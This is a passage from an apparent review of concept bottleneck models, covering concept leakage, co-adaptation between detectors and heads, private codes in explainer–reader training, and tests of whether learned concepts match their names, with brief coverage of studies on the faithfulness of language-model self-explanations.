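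In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez examine why a head does better with the detector's probabilities than with the true concepts. They warn that the gain corrupts the concept predictions and makes interventions less effective. The two causes they name are an insufficient concept set, as in the experiment with x, y and z, and a detector that isn't expressive enough. According to Makonnen and colleagues' summary, Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, so that the model can represent how the concepts occur together.

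The bird example shows why that matters even when no concept is missing. "Red wings" and "long tail" together identify all four species: A has both, B and C each have a different one, and D has neither. If a blurred photograph could equally well show A or D, the correct score for each concept is 0.5. The correct scores are the same if it could equally well show B or C. A head that receives only these scores has to treat all four species as equally likely in both cases, which gives a class loss of ln 4, or 1.386. If the detector shifts its scores slightly to mark which pair is possible, the loss can fall to ln 2, or 0.693. The class loss therefore rewards the detector for reporting inaccurate probabilities, because accurate ones can't express "both or neither".

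### Why the usual loss imposes no bottleneck

The experiments with sequential training show that leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward it. In the terms of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the concept loss makes each score sufficient to predict its concept but doesn't make it minimal, meaning free of other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as "red wings" could be read from it.

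A minimal score would meet the condition

I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ) = 0.

This condition means that the score gives no further information about the image to someone who already knows whether the bird has red wings. The four-score code violates it because, among birds with red wings, the code separates A from B. The condition is strict enough to rule out genuine uncertainty too. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.7 to a bird with red wings that stands in the shade, and that score carries information about the light. A detector can therefore violate the condition without having learned anything about the species.

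The paper measures what standard bottlenecks retain by withholding some known properties from the concept set and checking whether the trained representation still contains them. One network predicts a withheld property from the true concepts alone, and another also uses the representation. The difference between their losses estimates the leaked information. Dividing this difference by the total uncertainty about the property gives a percentage.

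The table shows the averages for withheld properties relevant to the label. MPI3D and Shapes3D consist of pictures of simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score.

| Data | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
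| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 27.2% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The bottleneck removed more than half of this information on Shapes3D, a fifth on MPI3D and almost none on the three photo datasets. Concept embeddings have more room for extra information, and on MPI3D and CIFAR-10 they retained more than an ordinary network did. But on Shapes3D and AwA2 they retained slightly less than the bottleneck did, so more room doesn't always lead to more leakage.

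The low figures for CUB and AwA2 are hard to interpret because the percentage is a share of all the uncertainty about a property, including the part that the true concepts already remove. If the chosen concepts nearly determine the withheld ones, even a representation that leaks everything will get a low figure. This is a likely explanation, since the ordinary network, which has no concept loss, scores just as low on these data.

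On the two artificial datasets, the standard bottleneck predicted every concept correctly and classified the shape with 99.9% accuracy on MPI3D and 100% on Shapes3D. Two other designs, which reduce the scores to yes-or-no values before the head receives them, reached only about 24% and 30%. All these models predicted the concepts equally well, so most of the standard bottleneck's accuracy in classifying shapes came from information that the concepts don't contain.

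Some of the retained information was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, the label doesn't depend on the scene's orientation, but the bottleneck's representation still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary network. On MPI3D, the bottleneck's representation removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about an irrelevant property, compared with 11.3% for an ordinary network. The class loss doesn't reward a model for keeping such information, so its presence supports the argument that the standard loss fails to remove it.

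### Estimating leakage

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real images, so researchers estimate them. Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the scores say about the label beyond what the true concepts say:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already defined leakage by the same formula. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and a second to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The average log loss of each classifier estimates the uncertainty that remains, and the first loss minus the second is the leakage. With the four scores in the bird example, the first classifier can't get below 0.693 nats, while the second can approach zero. The estimate is then 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

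This conditional measure can conflict with the earlier definition of task leakage. Suppose the "red wings" score is high for species A and C and low for B and D, so it tracks the tail instead of the wings. The score carries 1 bit about the species, as much as true wing colour does, so comparing I(Ĉ;Y) with I(C;Y) shows no leakage. The conditional measure is 1 bit, because anyone who knows both the wing colour and the score can identify the species.

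A conditional measure over the whole bottleneck can miss leakage between concepts when the set of concepts is complete. If the bottleneck contains both "red wings" and "long tail", the true concepts already identify the species, so the conditional measure is zero whatever the scores contain. The four-score version of "red wings" would still leak a full bit about the tail. Comparing one score with one concept can miss a score that has swapped its meaning for another.

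Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimator mainly on artificial data. They constructed the concept scores themselves instead of training a detector, and mixed in a controlled amount of information that the true concepts lacked. They then checked whether the estimate rose and fell with that amount. They used 30 levels of leakage, between 500 and 10,000 examples, and 50 or 200 concepts, and averaged the results over five runs.

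The estimates followed the true trend in nearly all settings, but their quality depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. A small neural network worked reasonably well when there was little noise, and a random forest's estimates often barely changed with the level of leakage. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity can't be, because extra information can't increase uncertainty on average. But a trained classifier can do worse when given more inputs than it can learn to use. So a low estimate may mean that the scores leak little or that the classifier didn't detect the leak.

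*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage without estimating uncertainty. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label and starts with the weakest. One linear classifier predicts the label from the true values of these concepts, and another predicts it from their concept scores. The leakage is the difference between the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. If the scores of weakly correlated concepts predict the label well, they must contain other information. The measure is easy to compute but detects only leakage that a linear classifier can use.

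Makonnen and colleagues also ran one preliminary test on a real joint bottleneck, trained on 10,000 artificial examples with a high potential for leakage. Estimated leakage fell steadily as λ rose, for every number of concepts they tried. The result fits the drop in accuracy that Mahinpei and colleagues saw with a large λ, and suggests that a heavier concept loss reduces leakage in practice, although the four-score calculation shows that it doesn't have to. But part of the measured fall could come from codes that have become too fine for the estimating classifier to distinguish. Decision trees would be a useful check, because they split data by the order of the values and can separate 0.999 from 0.99 as easily as 0.95 from 0.70.

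## Do the explainer and the classifier adapt to each other during training?

Leakage metrics measure the extra information in a concept score, but not whether another model's head could use it. Suppose two engineers train joint bottlenecks on the same bird photographs, and a "red wings" score of 0.7 marks species B in one model and species A in the other. Both models are accurate and leak equally, but if the engineers swapped the heads, each head would confuse the two species. This fit between one detector and one head is called co-adaptation, and swapping heads is the most direct test for it.

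### Exchanging detectors and heads

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained several joint bottlenecks separately, with the same data and settings but different random starting points. They then connected the detector of model b to the head of model a and computed the loss in accuracy:

Δ = Acc(head a, detector a) − Acc(head a, detector b).

If the scores mean the same thing in every model, Δ should be near zero.

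They trained five models on CUB, with all 112 concepts annotated and λ = 1, which gives 20 mismatched pairs of detector and head. Accuracy averaged 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% for the mismatched ones, a mean loss of 0.49 points. They conclude that detectors and heads are almost freely interchangeable.

The loss had a standard deviation of 2.65 points because one of the five detectors was weaker than the others. Connecting it to another model's head lowered performance by 4.7 to 5.0 points, while connecting its own head to a better detector raised performance by 3.3 to 3.7 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez therefore attribute the losses to weak detectors rather than a mismatch. Weak detectors explain the spread but not the average loss, because each detector has the same weight in the averages before and after the swaps, so differences in detector strength cancel out.

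A cleaner comparison, using their published accuracies, keeps the detector fixed and changes only the head. Each of the five detectors was most accurate with its own head, beating its average with the other four by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If the heads were interchangeable, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. So the detectors and heads had adapted to each other, but too slightly to matter much in practice.

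CUB with full annotations is a favourable case. The heads were trained on the detectors' scores, but were 99.5% accurate when given the annotated concepts instead. The true concepts therefore contain almost everything a head needs to name the species, so adding other information to the scores would do little to reduce the class loss. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez shuffled which concept each value belonged to, accuracy fell to 0.5%, chance level for 200 species, so the heads must rely on which concepts are present and not just on how many.

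The results were very different on the artificial pictures of coloured shapes with a weaker concept loss. Each picture shows one of three shapes, in one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of two positions. These options make ten yes-or-no concepts, and the task has five classes.

| λ | Original pairs | Mismatched pairs | Agreement with true concepts | Head given the true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
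| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

The exchange does not lower accuracy with λ = 1, but with λ = 0.01 mismatched pairs do no better than guessing among five classes. The agreement of 51.6% is also lower than the 60% that a detector would reach by always answering "absent", since every picture has four of the ten concepts.

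The accuracy of the mismatched pairs at λ = 0.01 had a standard deviation of 24.5 points. This may be because each detector has its own code for the five classes, so that another model's head takes the code for one class as the code for a different one. If the codes are arbitrary, an average of one class in five will match by chance, which gives a mean accuracy of 20% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Heads that merely guessed would all score close to 20%, with much less spread. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain the spread similarly, saying that each model learns its own arrangement of the concepts and a few arrangements happen to align.

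### What the exchange test can miss

A small loss doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. The detectors all learn from the same photographs, so they can learn the same shortcut. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A detector may then treat the background as evidence for the wings, even if it learns only from concept annotations. If every detector does this, exchanging the heads causes no loss.

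Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled backgrounds suggests that the explainer and the classifier adapt to each other during training. Errors were about as common under independent training, in which the detector and head can't adapt to each other.

Different detectors can also leak the same information. If the wings of species B are always paler than those of species A, several detectors may give B a lower "red wings" score, and any head can learn to use that score to tell the species apart. An exchange would then show no co-adaptation, even though the scores leak.

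The scores for one CUB photograph hint at a shared shortcut. For this picture of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and "all-purpose bill" scores of 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. Although legs and bills are separate parts of the bird, the same two detectors scored both concepts above 0.9, and another two scored both below 0.05. Detectors would produce this pattern if they first recognised the species and then reported the concepts listed for it. One photograph can't establish that they do so, but the strategy would work if every bird of a species has the same list, as in Koh and colleagues' version of CUB.

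Swapping one detector for another barely changes overall accuracy, but it can change the answer for a particular bird, as in the photograph. Averaging the five models raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.6%, which would be impossible if they all made the same mistakes.

The exchange test can also show a loss when nothing is wrong. Suppose one detector gives birds with red wings a score of 0.9 and other birds 0.1, while another gives them 0.45 and 0.05. Both separate the birds perfectly, but a head that counts wings as red only when the score is above 0.5 would treat every bird from the second detector as lacking red wings. A strong concept loss prevents most such differences because it pulls every score towards 0 or 1. The differences matter most when λ is small, which is also when the exchange test showed its largest losses. Adjusting the scale and offset of each concept's scores before the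 exchange would be a simple safeguard. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report no such adjustment, so differences in scale may account for part of the collapse on the coloured shapes.

### Training one detector with five heads

A detector that has to serve several heads can't fit the peculiarities of just one. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez therefore propose training one detector with five heads on the loss

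L = (1/5) · Σ_r L_class(ŷ_r, y) + λ · L_concept(ĉ, c),

where ŷ_r is the prediction of head r. Different starting weights alone wouldn't keep the heads different for long. Each head is a single linear layer, and for given concept scores its loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in, so all five would move towards the same solution. To keep them apart, concept dropout sets a random 20% of the scores to zero, separately for each head and each batch of images, and scales up the rest. This also stops a head from relying on a single score or on the number of high scores.

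Another version trains for 25 more epochs with a penalty on unreliable concepts. A concept counts as unreliable if the detector often gets it wrong on held-out images or if separately trained detectors disagree about it. The penalty is larger the more sensitive the class loss is to these concepts. The table shows the accuracy of mismatched pairs on the coloured shapes.

| λ | One head | Five heads | Five heads with penalty |
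|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 26.1% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.01 | 20.5% | 27.1% | 29.5% |

At λ = 0.1 the extra heads nearly double the accuracy of mismatched pairs, but these pairs still misclassify about half of the pictures. At λ = 0.01 the gain is small compared with a spread of more than 20 points. Raising λ to 1 solves the problem completely, so the extra heads are useful mainly where engineers can't rely on a strong concept loss. That may be the case when a language model supplied the annotations, since a strong loss would then also train the detector to reproduce the annotator's errors.

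On CUB, the extra heads brought no clear benefit. The mean loss in the exchange was 0.84 points with five heads and 0.49 with one. Accuracy was slightly higher with five heads (71.4% against 70.7%), but the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

The remedy probably falls short because the five heads train alongside the detector and can all learn the same code. Dropout forces the detector to spread the code over several scores, but the class loss still doesn't require the code to match the annotated concepts. At λ = 0.1, agreement with the true concepts rose only from 56.6% to 62.3%, just above the 60% that a detector would get by always predicting "absent".

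### How a private code develops

A code can develop from a small chance imbalance in the explainer's signals. For example, suppose an explainer sends one of two signals, and a reader predicts from it whether a bird belongs to species A or B. Because of its random starting weights, the explainer sends signal 1 for 55% of the A birds and 45% of the B birds. The reader lowers its loss by answering "A" to signal 1. The explainer then lowers its own loss by sending signal 1 more often for A, and soon the pair classifies every bird correctly. With slightly different starting weights, signal 1 would have come to mean B. An explainer from one pair and a reader from the other could therefore get every bird wrong, even though both pairs were always right before they were mixed.

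In Jethani and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the signal was the position of a single pixel. The separate predictor they propose as a safeguard works on the same principle as the exchange test.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer and a reader together on purpose and tried to rule out such codes. A finished, frozen classifier labels a text. The explainer picks a few words from the text, and the reader, a simple linear model, has to recover the classifier's prediction from them. The share of texts for which it succeeds is a form of fidelity. The pair trains on

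L = −log p(ŷ | m) + ‖h̃ − h‖²,

where m is the set of chosen words, ŷ is the classifier's prediction, h is the classifier's internal representation and h̃ is the explainer's estimate of it. The squared term is meant to make the explainer take account of how the classifier reached its decision.

An explainer that knows the prediction could signal it by picking "the" from every positive review and "of" from every negative one. Treviso and Martins therefore ban 127 such common words, called stop words. They also limit how often the explainer sees the prediction, to 20% of the time by the end of training.

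They compared the trained reader with people who saw the same words, using 200 texts for each of two tasks. The precautions seem to have worked on film reviews. The reader recovered 98.5% of the predictions from fewer than three words per review, and people recovered 96.75%. With the other explainers in the comparison, people recovered at most 89.25%. Even so, the classifier may have relied on something other than the chosen words.

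The other task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. People saw the whole second sentence but only the words the explainer chose from the first. The trained reader recovered 93.5% of the predictions and people only 58.0%, their worst result with any of the explainers. Treviso and Martins conclude that this task needs more sophisticated explainers. A private code could also explain the gap, since the trained reader would have learned it and people would not.

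Some of their other results fit that interpretation. When the explainer never saw the prediction, the reader recovered 80.7% of the predictions on validation data. Showing the explainer the prediction 20% of the time raised this to 93.4%, and always showing it raised this to 97.5%. These results don't prove that the explainer uses a code, because seeing the prediction also helps an explainer that doesn't use one to choose relevant words.

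Treviso and Martins looked for trivial codes by measuring the variety of the chosen words. On film reviews with full access, variety fell to 3.72 bits, equivalent to about 13 equally common words, compared with 9 to 11 bits for the other explainers. On the sentence pairs, it stayed at 9 bits or more at every level of access. The measure can detect an explainer that repeats a few words, but not a code that uses many different ones. The ban on stop words doesn't prevent every code either, because an explainer can build one from other words.

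In this set-up the classifier is frozen, so only the explainer and the reader can adapt to each other. A bottleneck's detector and head can also adapt to each other, but the head's output is the model's prediction as well. A person who looks at the concept scores is outside this training and knows only the concepts' names. A stricter exchange test would therefore connect each detector to a head trained only on the annotated concepts, which has never received scores from any detector.

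### When the parts start training together

Training two parts together can also fail because neither can learn from the other. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied this with a retriever that searches for explanations of earlier inputs and a classifier that uses them to predict a new input's label. In their main task, each input is a list of numbers, a hidden rule determines which numbers to count, and the explanations state the rule. With a trained retriever, accuracy was above 98%, about 37 points higher than without explanations.

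The retriever receives its gradient through the classifier, so the gradient is useful only if the classifier already makes some use of explanations. But the classifier can learn to use them only if the retriever finds relevant ones. Hase and Bansal's runs failed when they trained both from the first epoch, but succeeded when they began with a warm-up that trained only the classifier.

The retriever learned successfully when it began as a network already trained to compare sentences, but not when it began as a general language model. Adding random noise to its initial weights could also make retrieval impossible to learn. These results come from the artificial task. On three real datasets, retrieved explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

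In a concept-based model, as in one that retrieves examples, the gradient one part receives depends on the state of the other. The comparison is limited, because retrieved examples aren't concept scores and a detector with annotations has a useful signal of its own from the start. In a joint bottleneck, the head's initial random weights determine whether the class loss first pushes the "red wings" score up or down. A strong concept loss soon corrects such pushes, but a weak one may let them build up until the score acts as a code for the class.

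Engineers could try a warm-up here too, training the detector on the annotations for several epochs before the class loss can change it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez don't test this. Parekh and colleagues' delay of FLINT's fidelity loss doesn't show whether it would work, because without annotations the delay couldn't have tied the concepts to particular names.

### When the explanation is a text

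Language models can state an answer and explain it in the same text. Madsen and colleagues describe models that produce both a prediction and an explanation as one of three emerging approaches to interpretability, and they warn researchers not to assume such explanations are faithful. Two studies from June 2026 had contrasting results on whether training ties these explanations to the model.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model's explanations stay accurate when its behaviour changes. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained it to state how its answer would change without the hint. They found the correct explanations before training, by running the model with and without the hint, and never updated them. A second loss kept the model's answers close to the original ones, but they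 still drifted.

After training, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour in about 88% of cases and its old behaviour, which they had been trained on, in 78.5%. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the new one 79% of the time. This rate was 82% for judging personal disputes described on Reddit and 63% for deciding whether to refuse a request.

To check that the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain it. The copy matched that behaviour in only 78.5% of cases. They also taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explaining those answers. The model then correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of those questions and on 79.8% of new ones.

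They propose that the explanation comes to reuse the computation that produces the answer. To test this, they copied internal activations from one question into another and measured how far the answer and the explanation shifted. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the loss that kept its answers from changing, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

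Guo and colleagues suspect that explanations track the model only if the training explanations mostly agree with its current behaviour. When they controlled that agreement at every training step, the explanations tracked the model at 70% agreement or more but not at 60% or less. However, the explanations still tracked the model, though less accurately, when all the training explanations came from another model, Llama, which agreed with the original Qwen model on only 53% of questions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and an experiment with different learning rates also gave evidence against it.

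Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a model that receives a computer program, describes it in prose and then states facts about it in a fixed format, such as how its running time grows with the input. A small linear classifier learns to predict the correct facts from the model's internal representation of the prose, and the classifier's loss also changes that representation. The classifier's accuracy, which they call coupling, reached 98.6% by epoch 5, compared with at most 29% without the extra loss, but the model still gave false explanations.

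The model's prose never became faithful. For a sorting program, the model's fixed-format output gave the correct running time, but its prose described a program that adds up a list. In a controlled repeat, the prose gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Raising the weight of the classifier's loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because coupling was perfect within one epoch and the loss then had almost no gradient for the weight to multiply.

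But Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the prose on explanations of the wrong programs, so their experiment can't show how often prose would be false after ordinary training. It does show that information can be easy to read from the representation of an explanation without appearing in the explanation itself.

Unlike the texts in both studies, a bottleneck's concept scores are used directly by its head, so there is no separate prose that could contradict them. A closer parallel to the texts is Sarkar and colleagues' module beside the classifier, where a loss can likewise make "red wings" easy to read from z without making the main head use it. An experiment like the one in which Guo and colleagues copied activations could check this by copying parts of z from one bird photograph into another and seeing whether the score and the main head's answer change together.

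## Do the learned concepts mean what people take them to mean?

A detector can work with any head and still produce scores that people misread. If a score labelled "red wings" actually depends on the reeds behind the bird, the head's weights still correctly show how it uses the score, but a reader will conclude that the wings decided the answer. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether people understand a concept correctly.

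### Does a score depend on the part it names?

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made one of the first checks in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a concept score. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients as the input changes step by step from a baseline, here random noise, to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the photograph.

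One study trained joint and independent bottlenecks on CUB and made saliency maps for photographs on which both models got the concept right. For "wing pattern", both models' maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the mapping methods highlighted the leg in either model. So training the concept detector without the class loss, as in the independent model, didn't tie its score to the right part of the bird.

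A likely reason is that the annotations again gave every bird of a species the same list of concepts, so a detector could get the leg colour right by recognising the species. The class labels then shape the detector through the annotations, even in independent training. The knee annotations differ from X-ray to X-ray and would have been a better test, but the published maps show only birds. The maps are also unscored examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

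The training regime mattered in their other main experiment. They trained models on the knee X-rays with one of the ten concepts at a time and measured the root-mean-square error in the predicted grade. For comparison, they gave a head the radiologists' true value for the same concept.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
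| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any single concept score predicted the grade almost as well as all ten did. A score labelled "bone spurs" in such a model is mostly an estimate of the grade, so a doctor who read it as a measure of bone spurs would be misled. Scores from sequential training also predicted the grade better than the true concept did in several cases, by up to 0.09, which fits the evidence that scores can leak information about the grade without joint training.

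On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each concept mattered for the predicted species with how much it mattered to a head that received the true concepts. The R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They conclude that independent training may be the only regime that meets the aims of a bottleneck, although their maps show that it doesn't make the concept scores depend on the right parts of the image.

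A more direct test is to hide the part of the image that contains the concept. According to Sinha and Zhang, Raman and colleagues did this and found that bottleneck models still gave values for the hidden concept. This suggests that the scores draw on the rest of the image, which isn't always a fault. A birdwatcher who can't see a robin's breast will still say that it is red. But a detector that works this way gives the value typical of the species, so it will be wrong about an unusual bird, which is where a user most needs the explanation.

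### Building the map into the model

If maps made afterwards are unreliable, a model could instead compute its concept scores from maps. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a small layer to a frozen backbone to produce one map per concept. An attention mechanism combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to give the concept scores, and a linear head predicts the class from these scores. The map for a class is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by the head's weight for that concept and class.

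The added layers train jointly on a class loss, a concept loss and an entropy penalty that favours sparse maps. None of these losses uses outlines of the parts, so the model learns that an image contains a horn and that the map should be compact, but has no labels showing where the horn is.

The main test used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with 18 attributes, each outlined by hand. The table compares SL-CBM with a post-hoc bottleneck and with CSS, an earlier bottleneck built on CLIP. "Overlap" is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. The last column divides the shared area by the area of the map alone. Both measures are weighted by class accuracy.

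| Model | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Overlap | Share of map inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 90.2% | 40.0% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS | 98.7% | 85.7% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 99.1% | 90.2% | 16.2% | 44.6% |

SL-CBM loses no accuracy here. The paper also claims that it locates concepts better than the other methods, but its maps overlap the outlined part slightly less than those of CSS. A larger share of its map lies inside the outline, as one would expect from smaller maps, which extend less beyond the part but also cover less of it. Grad-CAM produced the maps for the other two models, while SL-CBM produced its own, so some of the difference may come from the mapping method and not from what the models learned.

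Zhang and colleagues also masked each image with its map and recorded how the model's confidence changed. SL-CBM scored 13.4% and CSS 10.5% on average gain in confidence, the measure they trust most. The post-hoc bottleneck had the lowest average drop, at 0.6% against 3.7% for SL-CBM. But a map that highlights nearly the whole image removes almost nothing, so it scores well on that measure without locating anything.

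On CUB, with a smaller backbone, SL-CBM reached 60.9% class accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the post-hoc bottleneck and 51.2% for CSS. A very large weight on the entropy penalty made the maps too sparse and sharply reduced performance.

A compact map over the wing doesn't prove that the score depends only on the wing. In a deep network, the numbers stored for one location contain information from other parts of the image, and SL-CBM's attention mechanism adds a summary of the whole photograph. Hiding the wing and checking whether the score changes would test this better than comparing the map's outline with the wing's.

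### Guessing a meaning from examples

People usually name an unsupervised concept after what its highest-scoring images have in common, but these images often share several things. If nine of the top ten photographs show red-winged birds among reeds, the concept could be the wings, the reeds or both. Ten images are also a tiny part of a test set such as ImageNet's, which has 50,000. The same concept may respond to something else at moderate scores, which may affect many more predictions than the top ten do.

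Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, show a case of this kind. One set of top images suggests the concept "black color", but the maps highlight only part of the black area, so the concept must be something else. FaCT is designed to make such maps exact. It uses a B-cos network, in which each layer computes

output = W(x) · x,

where x is the layer's input and W(x) is a table of weights that itself depends on x. There are no added constants. A chain of such layers is again a table of weights times the input, so the final output is a sum with one term for each number in the input.

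FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts between two layers. At each position in the image, usually only 8 to 32 concepts can be active. The autoencoder rebuilds the representation from them, and the later layers receive only this rebuilt version. Two sums then hold exactly:

class score = sum of the contributions of all concepts

concept score = sum of the contributions of all pixels.

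In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the class score. The network also classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both class scores, which helps to explain the mistake.

People can still misread an exact sum. As in SENN, the weights change with the image, so removing a concept that contributed 4.3% needn't lower the score by 4.3%. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution and found that accuracy fell faster than when they ordered them by two earlier measures of importance. In the earlier layers, much of the fall came from a few concepts that are active in every image and probably represent an average of the data. These concepts strongly affect the prediction but don't distinguish one image from another, so people can't easily interpret them. Accuracy still fell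 faster with FaCT's ordering when these concepts were left in place.

Adding the autoencoder lowers accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet and less than 1% on CUB, compared with the same B-cos network without it. It also adds less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

To check whether a concept responds to similar things in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use DINOv2, a separate image network. For each image I, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. The result is a list of numbers, e_I, that describes what the concept responded to. The consistency of the concept is

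Σ S_I · S_J · cos(e_I, e_J), summed over all pairs of different images,

where S_I is image I's share of the concept's total activation and cos is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus the consistency of a "concept" with random maps. Without this subtraction, methods that learn concepts for one class at a time would have an unfair advantage. Random maps have a consistency of about 0.0005 across ImageNet, but 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of the same class look alike anyway.

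FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 for consistency, compared with 0.09 for the original channels of the B-cos network. All 38 participants in a user study tended to give higher ratings to concepts with higher consistency scores, and for 20 of them the rank correlation was above 0.7.

In that study, each participant saw 46 sets of ten top images and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each set showed a single concept. FaCT's concepts got much better ratings than the original channels. For each of FaCT's 200 concepts, one group of participants saw the images with maps and another saw them without. The maps raised ratings most for concepts from an early layer, by about 0.5 points on average.

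That gain is less certain than it looks, because the published comparison covers only concepts whose average rating without maps was 2.5 or less. Some of these will have been rated low by chance, and a second group would have rated them higher even without maps. Each group also had only about four people, so the largest gains, such as 3 points for a "background" concept, depend on very few ratings.

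The study didn't check whether people had found the right meaning. Two people can both rate a concept 5 while having different things in mind. An automatic naming tool also had trouble finding the right meaning. For the concepts in the basketball photograph, it proposed "balls" and "jerseys", but it called the limbs "flexible" and a man in a sports shirt "rugby". Each name was the best of three suggestions for that concept.

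FaCT's concepts come from an already trained network, and some of them remain uninterpretable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest training the whole model from scratch with a penalty that favours interpretable concepts. They leave open whether a model without uninterpretable concepts could perform as well.

### Do networks learn the concepts that people choose?

Rocchi and colleagues compared the two kinds of concept by training sparse autoencoders and joint bottlenecks on the same representations. They then tested whether the autoencoders' directions could reproduce the bottlenecks' directions. Adding positive amounts of the autoencoders' directions produces a set of directions called a "concept cone". If the bottleneck's direction for "red wings" lies inside the cone, some mixture of the autoencoders' concepts gives exactly that direction.

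They measured agreement in several ways. Coverage is how fully the cone can rebuild the bottleneck's directions. R² is how much of the variation in the bottleneck's scores a linear formula can predict from the learned scores. The top-20 match is an F1 score, with 1 as the best result, that measures how well the most active learned concepts in an image match the most active ones in the bottleneck. The control was an untrained autoencoder with random directions. The ranges cover three backbones.

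| Measure | Data | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | CUB | 0.14–0.25 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Coverage | ImageNet | 0.01–0.17 | 0.87–0.91 |
| R² | CUB | 0.81–0.96 | 0.71–0.85 |
| R² | ImageNet | 0.71–0.77 | 0.20–0.32 |
| Top-20 match | CUB | 0.09–0.13 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Top-20 match | ImageNet | 0.14–0.17 | 0.04–0.05 |

Random directions score highest on coverage because they spread widely and form a large cone, so coverage is useless on its own. The high R² on CUB is also weak evidence, since random concepts do nearly as well. On ImageNet, random concepts do much worse, so training produces concepts that contain much of the information in the bottleneck's scores. But even there, few of the most active concepts match.

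Rocchi and colleagues prove that learned concepts can have a high R² and still match human concepts poorly. For example, there might be 100 human concepts, each present in a random half of the images, and 100 learned ones. Each learned score adds up all the human concepts but gives a different one very slightly more weight. A linear formula can recover every human concept perfectly from these scores, so R² is 1. Yet each learned score has a correlation of only about 0.1 with any human concept, and a person looking at the learned concepts one by one would recognise none of them.

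The comparison depends on the bottleneck representing human concepts well. A vision-language model produced the ImageNet annotations, and a joint bottleneck's concept scores may leak information about the class, in which case some of the agreement could reflect the class rather than the concept. Rocchi and colleagues report similar conclusions with other kinds of bottleneck.

### Do concepts help people decide?

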